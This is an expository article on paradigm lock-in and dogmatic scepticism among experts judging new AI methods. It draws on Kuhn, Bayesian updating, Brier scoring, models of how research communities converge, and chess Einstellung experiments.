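# Expert overconfidence in a prevailing paradigm and dogmatic scepticism about new AI methods

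## What paradigm lock-in and dogmatic scepticism mean

Paradigm lock-in is a research community's continued commitment to an approach after the evidence favours giving alternatives more weight. Dogmatic scepticism is doubt about a method that no obtainable evidence would reduce. Both matter in forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI), because forecasters judging a new method usually turn to those who know the field best, many of whom built their careers on a different method. Their knowledge makes their doubts worth hearing, but an outsider can rarely tell how much to discount those doubts for their investment in the older method.

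A recent case comes from language processing, where researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in the field about what followed. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, remembered his team discussing that summer whether to look into transformers and deciding that they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas thought the transformer was conceptually the wrong model of language, and he still does, but he did not foresee how much it could do with enough data. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave logic questions to GPT-3, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2020, to show his group that it was a party trick, but had to report back that it was much more than that. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) describes an "existential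 crisis" among many researchers in the field after the success of ChatGPT.

The magazine collected these memories when everyone already knew the outcome, and it did not ask the same people about other methods they had dismissed that later failed. The interviews therefore show that well-informed people can badly misjudge a new method, but not how often they do so, which is much harder to establish.

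### Kuhn's account of paradigms

Most writing on the problem takes its vocabulary from Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which defined paradigms as recognised achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". Newton's mechanics and Lavoisier's chemistry are examples. The word's meaning has since widened, and it now usually refers to the problems, methods and standards of success that a research community shares.

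Kuhn called research within a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. A jigsaw has a guaranteed solution and rules about what counts as one. Similarly, scientists who take a paradigm for granted choose problems they expect it to solve, and tend to set aside the rest as someone else's concern or not worth the time. When a scientist fails to solve one of the chosen problems, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

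Kuhn thought narrow attention was useful because it lets scientists study a part of nature "in a detail and depth that would otherwise be unimaginable". Few people would spend years building an instrument to measure a quantity unless they trusted the theory that makes the quantity important. Commitment to a paradigm also helps scientists find its faults, because only someone who knows precisely what to expect will notice that a result is slightly off.

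Kuhn calls such a result an anomaly, a violation of what the paradigm leads scientists to expect. Anomalies alone do not overturn a theory, since every theory always has some. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* gives two examples. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point where it comes closest to the earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. Some proposed changing the law of gravity, but most waited, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong and the law could stand. Physicists were just as patient about the motion of Mercury, which also disagreed with Newton's theory, but that discrepancy disappeared only when Einstein's general relativity replaced the theory. Waiting was the right policy for the moon but led physicists to miss a sign of a deeper fault in the case of Mercury, and at the time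 they had no easy way to tell which kind of anomaly they faced.

If an anomaly remains unsolved long enough, or blocks something people badly need, the field may enter a crisis. Kuhn described three ways a crisis can end. Scientists may solve the problem within the old paradigm, leave it for a later generation with better tools, or propose a rival paradigm and argue over whether to accept it. They do not abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it.

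The contest between paradigms matters most to a forecaster because a young paradigm usually has few results to judge it by. Copernicus's system, for example, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Kuhn argued that science would have had very few major revolutions if people had judged every new paradigm only by the problems it had already solved. Early supporters have to rely on its promise. Kuhn added that people who abandon a tradition on aesthetic grounds alone often turn out to have been misled.

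Other scientists never convert, and Kuhn quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths prevail because their opponents eventually die. Kuhn thought a historian could find people who were unreasonable to resist for so long, but no point at which resistance became illogical.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea of lock-in, which assumes that evidence can favour a change. Separating what a scientist works on from what she believes resolves much of the difficulty. An expert in an older method can sensibly keep developing it, and the field may be better off if somebody does, while she assigns a fair probability to the rival. A forecaster needs to know that probability and can ignore her choice of project. Problems arise when the commitment that makes her good at the work also determines the probability she gives the rival, or when too few people explore the rival to produce the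 evidence needed to judge it.

Philosophers have disputed how healthy normal science is. Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, collected replies to Kuhn, including Karl Popper's "Normal Science and its Dangers" and John Watkins's "Against 'Normal Science'". Some of the danger may come from career pressures more than from psychology. In Science News' *Replacing paradigms requires open minds*, the Harvard cosmologist Abraham Loeb argues that young astrophysicists, who spend years in posts without job security, support the views of the senior colleagues who sit on selection committees. This is one scientist's opinion of one field, but it describes how a community could become locked into a paradigm even if each member privately keeps an open mind.

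### Paradigms in AI

Dhar (2023) applied Kuhn's scheme to AI in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*. The early paradigm was symbolic AI, which people build from explicit rules and symbols. Engineers questioned experts such as doctors or geologists and wrote down their knowledge as IF/THEN rules for a program to apply. Extracting this knowledge could take years, and the systems became brittle as they grew. The main rival was the neural network, which many experts once dismissed. A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. A large language model is a large neural network that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and reason.

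Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, data or computing power. For example, GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as OpenAI's previous version. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems.

Kuhn's scheme fits AI only loosely. He drew his cases from physical science, whereas AI is largely engineering, and people can often settle an argument about a program by running it. Experts also don't always resist new methods. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of crowdsourcing research, mentions that computer vision researchers eagerly adopted deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

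Kuhn noticed that supporters of rival paradigms often disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, so neither side's successes impress the other. This observation carries over well to AI. In the years before GPT-3, Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the results submitted to a benchmark leaderboard. He told Quanta Magazine that he saw more and more old or simple ideas scaled up, and came to expect powerful general systems from scale. Once GPT-3 was out, Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen stopped seeing the point of making another benchmark. She thought testing a company's model was "product testing for free" and did not answer a research question, so higher scores could not have settled her disagreement with Bowman.

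### Doubt, hype and the two errors

Calibrated scepticism is doubt that a person states as a probability and revises as evidence arrives. It can be severe. Suppose someone gives a method a 2% chance of passing a certain test within three years. She is a calibrated sceptic if she would raise that figure after good early results, and if things she gives a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. A dogmatic sceptic may also start at 2% but differs in how she responds to evidence, so a single statement of doubt is seldom enough to tell the two apart. Potts's doubt about GPT-3 was strong but not dogmatic. He expected it to fail, chose questions that he thought would expose it, and changed his mind when they did not.

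Some doubts are not forecasts at all. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model which learns only from the form of language could never engage with its meaning. Good performance does not refute that, since they had allowed for fluent performance from the start. It would be a mistake to call them dogmatic on that ground, and an equal mistake to read their argument as a prediction that such models will fail at useful tasks. (Bender has separately called chatbot-based solutions "a dead end", which is closer to a forecast.)

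Hype means claiming more for a method than its evidence supports. A current example is the world model, a system that learns to predict what will follow from an action, which many researchers hope will overcome the weaknesses of language models. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC learned from over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot data. In controlled laboratory trials, it then completed 65% to 80% of tasks that required a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. The result supports the claim that learning from video helps robots handle new objects, but it gives very little support to the claim that world models lead to general intelligence. Citing it for the second claim is hype, even if that claim later turns out to be true. Vague terms make such hype easier. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted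 in 蒋's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), observes that "world model" has become a label for whatever current systems lack.

Enthusiasts can be as hard to persuade as sceptics. In late 2023 the computer scientist Yejin Choi presented evidence that the latest GPT models were very bad at multiplying three- or four-digit numbers. People who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly. She told Quanta Magazine that they reacted almost as if she had hurt their baby.

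A forecaster can therefore go wrong by rejecting a method that works or by embracing one that fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 new methods appear and 10 of them will eventually work. A forecaster who rejects them all misses 10 successes, and one who embraces them all backs 90 failures. If 80% of the good methods and 20% of the bad ones pass an early trial, a forecaster who backs whatever passes will back 8 successes and 18 failures. A stricter trial, which 50% of the good methods and 10% of the bad ones pass, cuts the failures to 9 but raises the number of missed successes from 2 to 5. Making the trial stricter or easier reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both takes better evidence.

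The hypothetical example also shows that a good record of dismissing things is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster with no skill could be right 90% of the time by rejecting everything.

### Three claims that people confuse

"This method will succeed" can mean that the method will keep improving, that it will reach human-level ability, or that it will change the economy. Evidence for one of these claims may barely support the others, and people arguing about AI often switch between them.

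Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that large language models will lead to human-level ability, but he does not dismiss them entirely. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes how he left Meta to build world models at a new company and why he considers large language models a dead end. In October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, he granted that they do very well at programming and mathematics. His argument, as set out in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, rests partly on a comparison of data: a large model trains on some 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words), or about 100 terabytes, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone, at 2 megabytes a second over 16,000 waking hours.

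One can question the comparison because a byte of video and a byte of text may not carry equally useful information, and because it concerns only systems that learn from text alone. But a better score on a programming benchmark doesn't answer it, since LeCun has already conceded such gains.

The economic claim is also separate. Expert systems, the main product of symbolic AI, helped firms to configure computers and plan taxes without anything like general ability. A system of human-level ability, however, might change little for years if it cost too much to run or if firms were slow to reorganise around it. Dhar's claim that pre-trained models are a general purpose technology concerns their use across the whole economy, so benchmark scores cannot confirm it.

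### Scoring a forecast

Sceptics and enthusiasts can be compared by the same rule if both state their forecasts as probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. A single surprise doesn't show that someone who gave it a 2% chance was poorly calibrated, because about one in fifty such events should happen.

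The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, does give a number for a single forecast. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Three forecasts of the same event score as follows.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
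|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.960 |

The table is symmetrical, so the confident sceptic and the confident enthusiast receive the same penalty for the same mistake. Because the error is squared, a 2% forecast that turns out wrong receives nearly four times the penalty of a 50% forecast, which amounts to admitting ignorance.

The rule also rewards honesty. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can remove it. The first is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. If *q* is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% averages 0.160, one who says 2% averages about 0.192, one who says 50% averages 0.250, and one who says 98% averages about 0.768. The stubborn sceptic who says 2% does worse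 than the calibrated forecaster but better than the one who says 50%. Where most new methods fail, excessive doubt worsens the average score only slightly, which may be one reason why it survives.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that a community of sensible people may settle on the worse of two approaches, and under what assumptions, but not how often real communities do so. Experiments on experts provide better evidence about causes, because the experimenter can vary one thing and hold the rest constant, though a short laboratory task is very different from deciding where to spend a career. Studies of scientific communities examine real papers and careers, but it is harder to isolate causes in them, because when a field changes direction after some event, several other things have usually changed as well.

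Histories of AI methods supply details that other kinds of evidence lack, such as who doubted a method, why they doubted it and what evidence was available at the time. But these histories are prone to selection bias, because people remember the dismissed methods that later succeeded and forget the ones that deserved dismissal. Cases of mistaken doubt therefore mean little unless they are compared with cases of justified doubt.

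Scored forecasts measure sceptics and enthusiasts on the same scale and are the most direct evidence of who has been too confident. However, they cover only questions that have clear answers and have already come due, and one unexpected advance can decide many of them at once. Surveys show what researchers believe and how much they disagree, but not who is right. Tests of forecasting practice measure whether a particular habit, such as starting from how often similar things have happened before, improves people's scores. Forecasters can apply those results directly if a habit that helps with questions that close within months also helps with slower questions about a new method.

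## Theoretical models of how a research community settles on the wrong approach

A community's view of a new method starts with what its members individually make of the evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the standard account of how one person should do this. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 1% becomes 1 to 99:

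odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the earlier example, 50% of the good methods and 10% of the bad ones pass the stricter trial, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5.

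Suppose a new method passes three such trials. If the results are independent given whether the method works, the ratios multiply to 125. A sceptic who began at 1% now has odds of 125 to 99, or a probability of about 56%. The table shows how she and two more extreme sceptics should respond.

| Prior | After one result | After two | After three | If all three share a source and jointly carry a ratio of 10 |
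|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 20% | 56% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sceptic who started at 0.01% still expects the method to fail, but she isn't dogmatic. Her probability has risen more than a hundredfold, and three more independent passes would take it to about 61%. If someone asked her only whether the method would work, she would say "no" both before and after the three trials, and they might wrongly conclude that she had ignored the results.

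A sceptic who starts with a probability of zero can never revise it, because zero times anything is zero. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The rule also applies to an enthusiast who starts at 100%, because no failure can lower that estimate.

People with a sensible prior can also be dogmatic if they treat every possible result as uninformative. One way to detect this is to ask how a failure would have changed their view. Half of the good methods fail the strict trial and 90% of the bad ones do, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.56 and should lower a 1% prior to about 0.56%. Anyone who accepts that reduction also has to accept the increase after a pass. Someone who counts the failures but explains away the passes violates Bayes' rule,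 even if her prior was reasonable.

Results that seem independent often are not. For example, three teams may have used the same flawed benchmark. The first result may still have a likelihood ratio of 5, but any flaw that could have produced it by mistake would probably produce the other two as well, so they add little. If the three together have a ratio of only 10, the 1% prior should rise to about 9%. A reader who multiplies the ratios anyway will count much the same evidence three times and reach 56%. Hype can grow this way without anyone lying, when demonstrations, press reports and expert praise all go back to one result. Unjustified doubt can grow the same way. If three critics repeat one failed test and a reader gives each a ratio of one-fifth, she will fall from 50% to below 1%, when a joint ratio of one-tenth would justify about 9%.

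### When evidence depends on what people try

Researchers can apply Bayes' rule only to evidence they have, and they get evidence about a method only if somebody tries it. People prefer to try methods they already think are good. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built the best-known model of this problem in papers published in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) illustrates the model with doctors who choose between two drugs, learn how well a drug works by prescribing it, and share results with colleagues.

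The 2010 version works as follows.

1. Each simulated scientist starts with a random belief about how often each of two methods succeeds. The true success rates differ by only 0.001.
2. In each round she picks the method she currently rates higher, uses it 1,000 times and counts the successes.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she has links to.
4. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.
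5. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether everyone has settled on the better method.

Even a scientist working alone can settle on the worse method. Zollman imagined one who thinks that method A succeeds 25% of the time and method B 75%. She is right about B, but A actually succeeds 80% of the time. She uses B, finds that it works as well as she expected, and never learns that A is better.

Colleagues can correct such errors because some of them start with different beliefs. But in Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled sooner, and more often on the worse method, than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. When the better method has a run of bad luck in a fully connected group, everyone sees the poor results at once. If they all drop the method, nobody produces the results that would show their mistake.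 In a ring, only a few people see the poor results, and others keep testing the method. The simulated scientists all reason correctly from what they see, so a community can get stuck on the worse method even if none of its members is dogmatic.

Zollman also found that stubbornness can help a group. When he gave the scientists very strong starting beliefs, the fully connected groups became the most reliable, because nobody abandoned a method after one bad run. The rings became the least reliable, because too little evidence reached each scientist to change their beliefs before the simulation ended. A community therefore benefits from disagreement that lasts a while and then ends. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, a review of such models, warns that the mechanisms that keep disagreement alive can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. These results do not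 defend dogmatic scepticism as defined here, because even the most stubborn of Zollman's scientists would change her mind given enough data.

Zollman's historical example was the stomach ulcer, which some doctors blamed on acid and others on bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant species well. According to Zollman, this large and apparently careful study led nearly everyone to abandon the bacterial idea until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the responsible bacterium about three decades later.

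Palmer's study probably did not turn researchers away from the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, because most had apparently dropped it before he published. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 they analysed, 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it, and only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Other scientists had failed to replicate earlier claims about particular bacteria, surgeons were getting good results by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors blamed stress. The search covered mainly American papers and begins too late to show how the bacterial idea lost its support, so a misleading result might still have spread earlier, but Palmer's study can no longer serve as the standard example.

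Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find, partly because a widely read mistake also reaches more people who can spot it. Zollman's model omits this effect because its scientists accept all data as sound and cannot notice errors, such as a colleague using the wrong stain.

The model's result also depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2% when the methods' success rates differed by 0.01 instead of 0.001, and it vanished once they differed by 0.025. The ring also added little in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups found the better method 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds, while rings always found it but took 1,977 rounds.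 Limiting communication helped noticeably only when the methods were nearly equal, there were few scientists, or each batch of data was small.

Those conditions make the danger hard to judge in AI. A field where each test requires an expensive training run may be closer to the hard case than one where anybody can repeat an experiment overnight, but the methods forecasters care about most may differ by much more than 0.001. The simulations cannot settle this, and Rosenstock and colleagues treat them as "how-potentially" stories, which point to something worth investigating without showing how often it happens in real communities.

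They also point out that withholding good data is a strange way to address a shortage of good data. A field could instead require more evidence before dropping a theory, or keep some people testing the less promising option. In a related 2016 model by Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld, scientists sometimes try the method they rate lower. If they do this often enough, full communication improves their results.

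### When evaluators favour their own side

Scientists in Zollman's model want only to use the better method, but the model leaves out that scientists also decide whom to hire and promote. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field in which senior scientists slightly favour candidates who share their paradigm.

The field has two paradigms. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Senior scientists train students, who keep their adviser's paradigm for life. Each student eventually applies for tenure (a permanent post), and a randomly chosen senior scientist decides whether to grant it. Those who fail leave academia.

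An unbiased evaluator rejects a candidate from the better paradigm with probability α and a candidate from the worse one with a higher probability, 1 − β, where β is the chance that the worse paradigm's candidate is accepted. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the field's power, after the statistical term for the chance that a test rejects a false hypothesis. Bias, written ε, makes evaluators more likely to reject candidates from the other paradigm and less likely to reject those from their own. For example, an evaluator from the worse paradigm rejects a candidate from the better one with probability (1 + ε)α, while an evaluator from the better paradigm does so with probability (1 − ε)α.

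If there is no bias, the better paradigm always wins in the end, though low power slows it down. With bias, it is certain to win only if

power ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε)

If power is lower than that, the better paradigm wins only if its initial share of senior scientists exceeds a threshold:

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β)ε)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unbiased evaluators reject 40% of candidates from the better paradigm and 50% of those from the worse one, and that bias is 20%. The better paradigm would be certain to win if the field's power were above about 57%. Power is only 50% here, so the better paradigm needs to start with more than 22% of the senior posts to win. If it starts with 10%, about 54% of its candidates get tenure, compared with about 58% of candidates from the worse paradigm. The better paradigm then shrinks, its candidates meet even fewer evaluators from their own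 side, and it eventually disappears, even though both sides are equally biased.

Without bias, 60% of the better paradigm's candidates and 50% of the others get tenure. In Bayes' rule, getting tenure therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favour of the better paradigm, and a modest preference for one's own side easily outweighs evidence that weak. If power rose to 60%, the same 20% bias could not stop the better paradigm from winning, whatever its initial share.

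Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate their theory with two kinds of historical cases. Few astronomers adopted Copernicus's system until Galileo's telescope provided observations that Ptolemy's could not easily explain. In medicine, good tests existed but did not affect careers. By 1961 the surgeon George Crile had statistics suggesting that radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than less drastic surgery. The operation still made up 86% of surgical treatments for the disease in 1968, and a large randomised trial confirmed Crile's finding only in 1981. Trainee surgeons advanced by showing that they could perform the operation, so evidence against it had no effect on who joined the profession. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they do not test the theory, because Akerlof and Michaillat chose them to illustrate it.

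The model's most important assumption is that scientists never change paradigms. This follows Planck's remark about opponents who eventually die, but some researchers do change their minds, as Christopher Potts did about GPT-3 after testing it. If enough people respond to results, the better paradigm can recover without controlling appointments. The model also assumes that rejected scientists have nowhere else to go, but in AI they may find work at a company such as Google, where the transformer was developed. The result still holds under several changes that might seem to save the better paradigm, such as letting committees decide or giving its adherents more students.

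### Working on a method without believing in it

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a community should divide its efforts when everyone agrees on the evidence. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and they all know that crystallography is more promising. If each chooses the more promising method, nobody builds models, and the community will never find the structure if crystallography fails on this molecule.

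In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly extra effort pays off. Early recruits to a method add more than later ones, so at some point the next chemist would contribute more by building models. If the field has *N* chemists, the best number to assign to crystallography is

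*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

where *p*₁ belongs to crystallography and *p*₂ to model building. To see the size of the benefit, take 100 chemists, set *p*₁ at 60%, *p*₂ at 30% and *k* at 0.05. If all 100 use crystallography, their chance of success is about 60%. The best division assigns 57 to crystallography and 43 to model building, and raises the chance to about 83%. A field of only ten chemists, however, should put everyone on crystallography.

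Part of that gain comes from Kitcher's assumption that the two methods cannot both work, which he made to simplify the algebra. If their successes were independent, the same division would give about 68%, a much smaller improvement over 60%.

Chemists can divide themselves between methods even if each acts out of self-interest. Kitcher supposed that they all want a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A method then becomes less attractive when many chemists use it, because each has a smaller chance of the prize. With the numbers above, 72 chemists would end up using crystallography and 28 would use model building, and the field's chance of success would be about 81%.

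Ambition is less effective at drawing researchers to a new method when the method needs many people before it produces anything. A chemist who switches alone gains nothing, so all of them may stay with crystallography even though the field would benefit if a group moved. Kitcher suggested that laboratory heads who can move their whole staff to the new method may solve this problem.

Kitcher's model gives a reason for the earlier distinction between what a scientist works on and what she believes. In the example, all 43 chemists who build models think model building is the less promising method, so a forecaster who took their work as a sign that they favoured it would be wrong about every one. Kitcher did not think the distinction alone explained why a scientist would work on the weaker theory, because someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has a reason to pursue the better-supported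 theory as well as believe it. Working on the weaker one makes sense once she considers what her colleagues are already doing.

Kitcher gave continental drift as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off because they did, even if the evidence then favoured their opponents.

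Kitcher's argument assumes that scientists can estimate each method's chances and that everyone will recognise the right answer when it appears. The second assumption largely explains why self-interest helps in his model and hurts in Akerlof and Michaillat's. Kitcher's prize goes to whoever is right, whereas scientists in Akerlof and Michaillat's model depend for posts on people who may hold the opposing view and have only weak tests to guide them. In AI, people can often check whether a program performs a task, so self-interest should help when the claim is about performance. It is easier to imagine self-interest hurting when the claim is about human-level ability, because researchers disagree over what would count as success.

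### Is all of science stuck?

In some recent models, scientists search among many methods instead of choosing between two. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a research strategy is a list of decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several others. Simulated scientists copy their most successful neighbour if that would improve their own results. In this kind of search, a strategy can be a local optimum, meaning that it is better than every small variation on it, and still be far from the best.

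Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that science as a whole is in this position. He compares it to gradient descent, the procedure by which engineers train neural networks, in which a program repeatedly makes whatever small change most reduces its error. Scientists likewise improve the framework they have, and may never reach a better one that would require them to get worse first. He blames habits of thought, mathematical notation, and the way institutions train, publish and fund researchers, as well as wars that steered research towards military needs. (In AI, the available hardware may play a similar part by favouring methods that suit it.)

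Mabrok's examples include the statistical tests that journals expect and the vector calculus that physicists learn in place of a more general algebra from the 1870s. He also discusses the theory of lift at length. The standard account, which Martin Kutta developed in the early twentieth century, requires a wing with a single sharp trailing edge. In 2022, Haithem Taha and a colleague published an alternative derived from a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics. Mabrok says it covers shapes that Kutta's theory cannot.

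Mabrok's thesis is a plausible account of how lock-in might arise, but a weak argument that it has arisen. He compares the "explanatory cost" of current science with that of the best possible framework. He defines this as a combination of what a framework fails to explain, how hard its predictions are to compute and how far it obscures nature's structure, but he never measures it for any framework. He also runs no simulation, so nobody can vary his assumptions as Rosenstock and colleagues varied Zollman's. He suggests that turbulence is hard partly because physicists describe fluids with the wrong mathematics, but he has no way to rule out the ordinary explanation that the problem is inherently hard.

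He considers the objection that science escapes local optima through revolutions such as relativity and quantum mechanics. He replies that revolutions are too rare and preserve too much of the old mathematics. But he doesn't say how many would be enough, and scientists may have kept the old mathematics because it worked.

Mabrok hopes that AI systems, which have no careers to protect, will match forgotten ideas to current problems. He admits that they learn from the existing literature and could entrench it further if scientists use them mainly to speed up established methods. His argument gives little reason to expect one outcome over the other.

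His broadest claim is that science is almost certainly not the best that the same effort could have produced. This is hard to deny, because a search among so many possible frameworks would almost certainly miss the best one. But the claim applies to every field, so it doesn't help a forecaster decide which neglected idea deserves more weight. Researchers ignore some good ideas for the reasons Mabrok describes, but they also ignore many ideas because they are bad, so learning that a field has passed over a method should usually lower a forecaster's estimate of the probability that it works. A result like Taha's, if it holds up, is much better evidence that a neglected approach is promising, because it shows the approach solving problems that the established one could not.

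## Experiments on how expertise affects openness to new ideas

Zollman's simulated scientists weigh every result correctly, while Akerlof and Michaillat's never change their minds. Real experts presumably fall somewhere in between. Psychologists have tried to find out where, mostly by giving participants problems to which only the researchers know the best answer.

### A familiar solution that hides a better one

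In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out water with imaginary jugs. In one example from *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After five problems of this kind, Luchins set two that also had a shorter solution. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units, for instance, one can get 20 by the practised method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) or by taking 3 from 23.

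More than 80% of the volunteers missed the shorter method. Luchins then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it. Among people who had skipped the five practice problems, only 5% failed. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. It occurs when a solution that comes readily to mind prevents people from finding a better one.

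Five practice problems are too few to make someone an expert. Chess allows a better test because players earn ratings from their results against each other, usually on a scale with an average of 1500 points and a standard deviation of 200. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed 34 strong players a position with two ways to win. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that players learn when young, in which White sacrifices the queen so that a black piece blocks its own king's escape. The other was less familiar but took only three moves.

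The players were told to find the shortest win and had unlimited time. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter win. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

| Players (number) | Found the three-move win when the smothered mate was possible | Found it when the smothered mate was impossible |
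|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 100% | – |
| International Masters (6) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (11) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | – | 63% |
| Class B (8) | – | 13% |
| Class C, average players (8) | – | 0% |

Everyone who missed the three-move win found it once the bishop had moved, so they had the necessary knowledge. When the smothered mate was available, International Masters performed at roughly the level of Class A players, who are three standard deviations weaker. Masters dropped to about the level of Class B, and Candidate Masters to about Class C. A player that much weaker has almost no chance in an ordinary game. The groups were small (50% of the International Masters was three people), but a second experiment, with 36 other strong players and four new positions, produced a drop of about the same size.

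The players who failed had all looked for a shorter win after spotting the smothered mate, and they searched for about as long as those who succeeded. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a later experiment in which the team tracked the eye movements of Candidate Masters. While these players believed they were looking for alternatives, their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. None of them found the shorter win. When the researchers told players afterwards that it existed, one replied, "No, it is impossible", according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*.

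The familiar solution still slowed experts down after it was removed. Experts who started with the second position solved it in 37 seconds, whereas equally strong players who had already seen the smothered mate took 78 seconds.

An expert can therefore sincerely say she has looked for something better when she has mostly been looking at what she already knew. Other experts underestimate how often this happens. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve strong players and asked how many of their peers would find the better one. The table gives their predictions for the second experiment and the actual results. The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to a player's report of finding nothing better, assuming a 50% prior chance that a better move exists and that players never report one that does not exist.

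| Players | Predicted to find the better move | Actually found it | Chance it exists after "nothing better", if the predictions were right | The same chance, using the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters and grandmasters | 97% | 92% | 3% | 7% |
| Masters | 89% | 69% | 10% | 24% |
| Candidate Masters | 73% | 35% | 21% | 39% |

If a Candidate Master searches for a better solution and finds none, the probability that one exists falls only from 50% to 39%, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Nobody has comparable figures for AI researchers, but the same calculation would apply to an expert who says she has considered the alternatives to her method and found none promising.

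### Why the strongest players did better

The grandmasters did best in these experiments, which is evidence against a general rule that too much knowledge makes people rigid. Some psychologists had concluded that it does, and Kuhn wrote that the inventors of new paradigms have almost always been very young or very new to their field. A drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding the better solution by a factor of 3.67 in the first experiment and 1.82 in the second. The team also tried the original smothered-mate position on players below Candidate Master, and all of them missed the shorter win.

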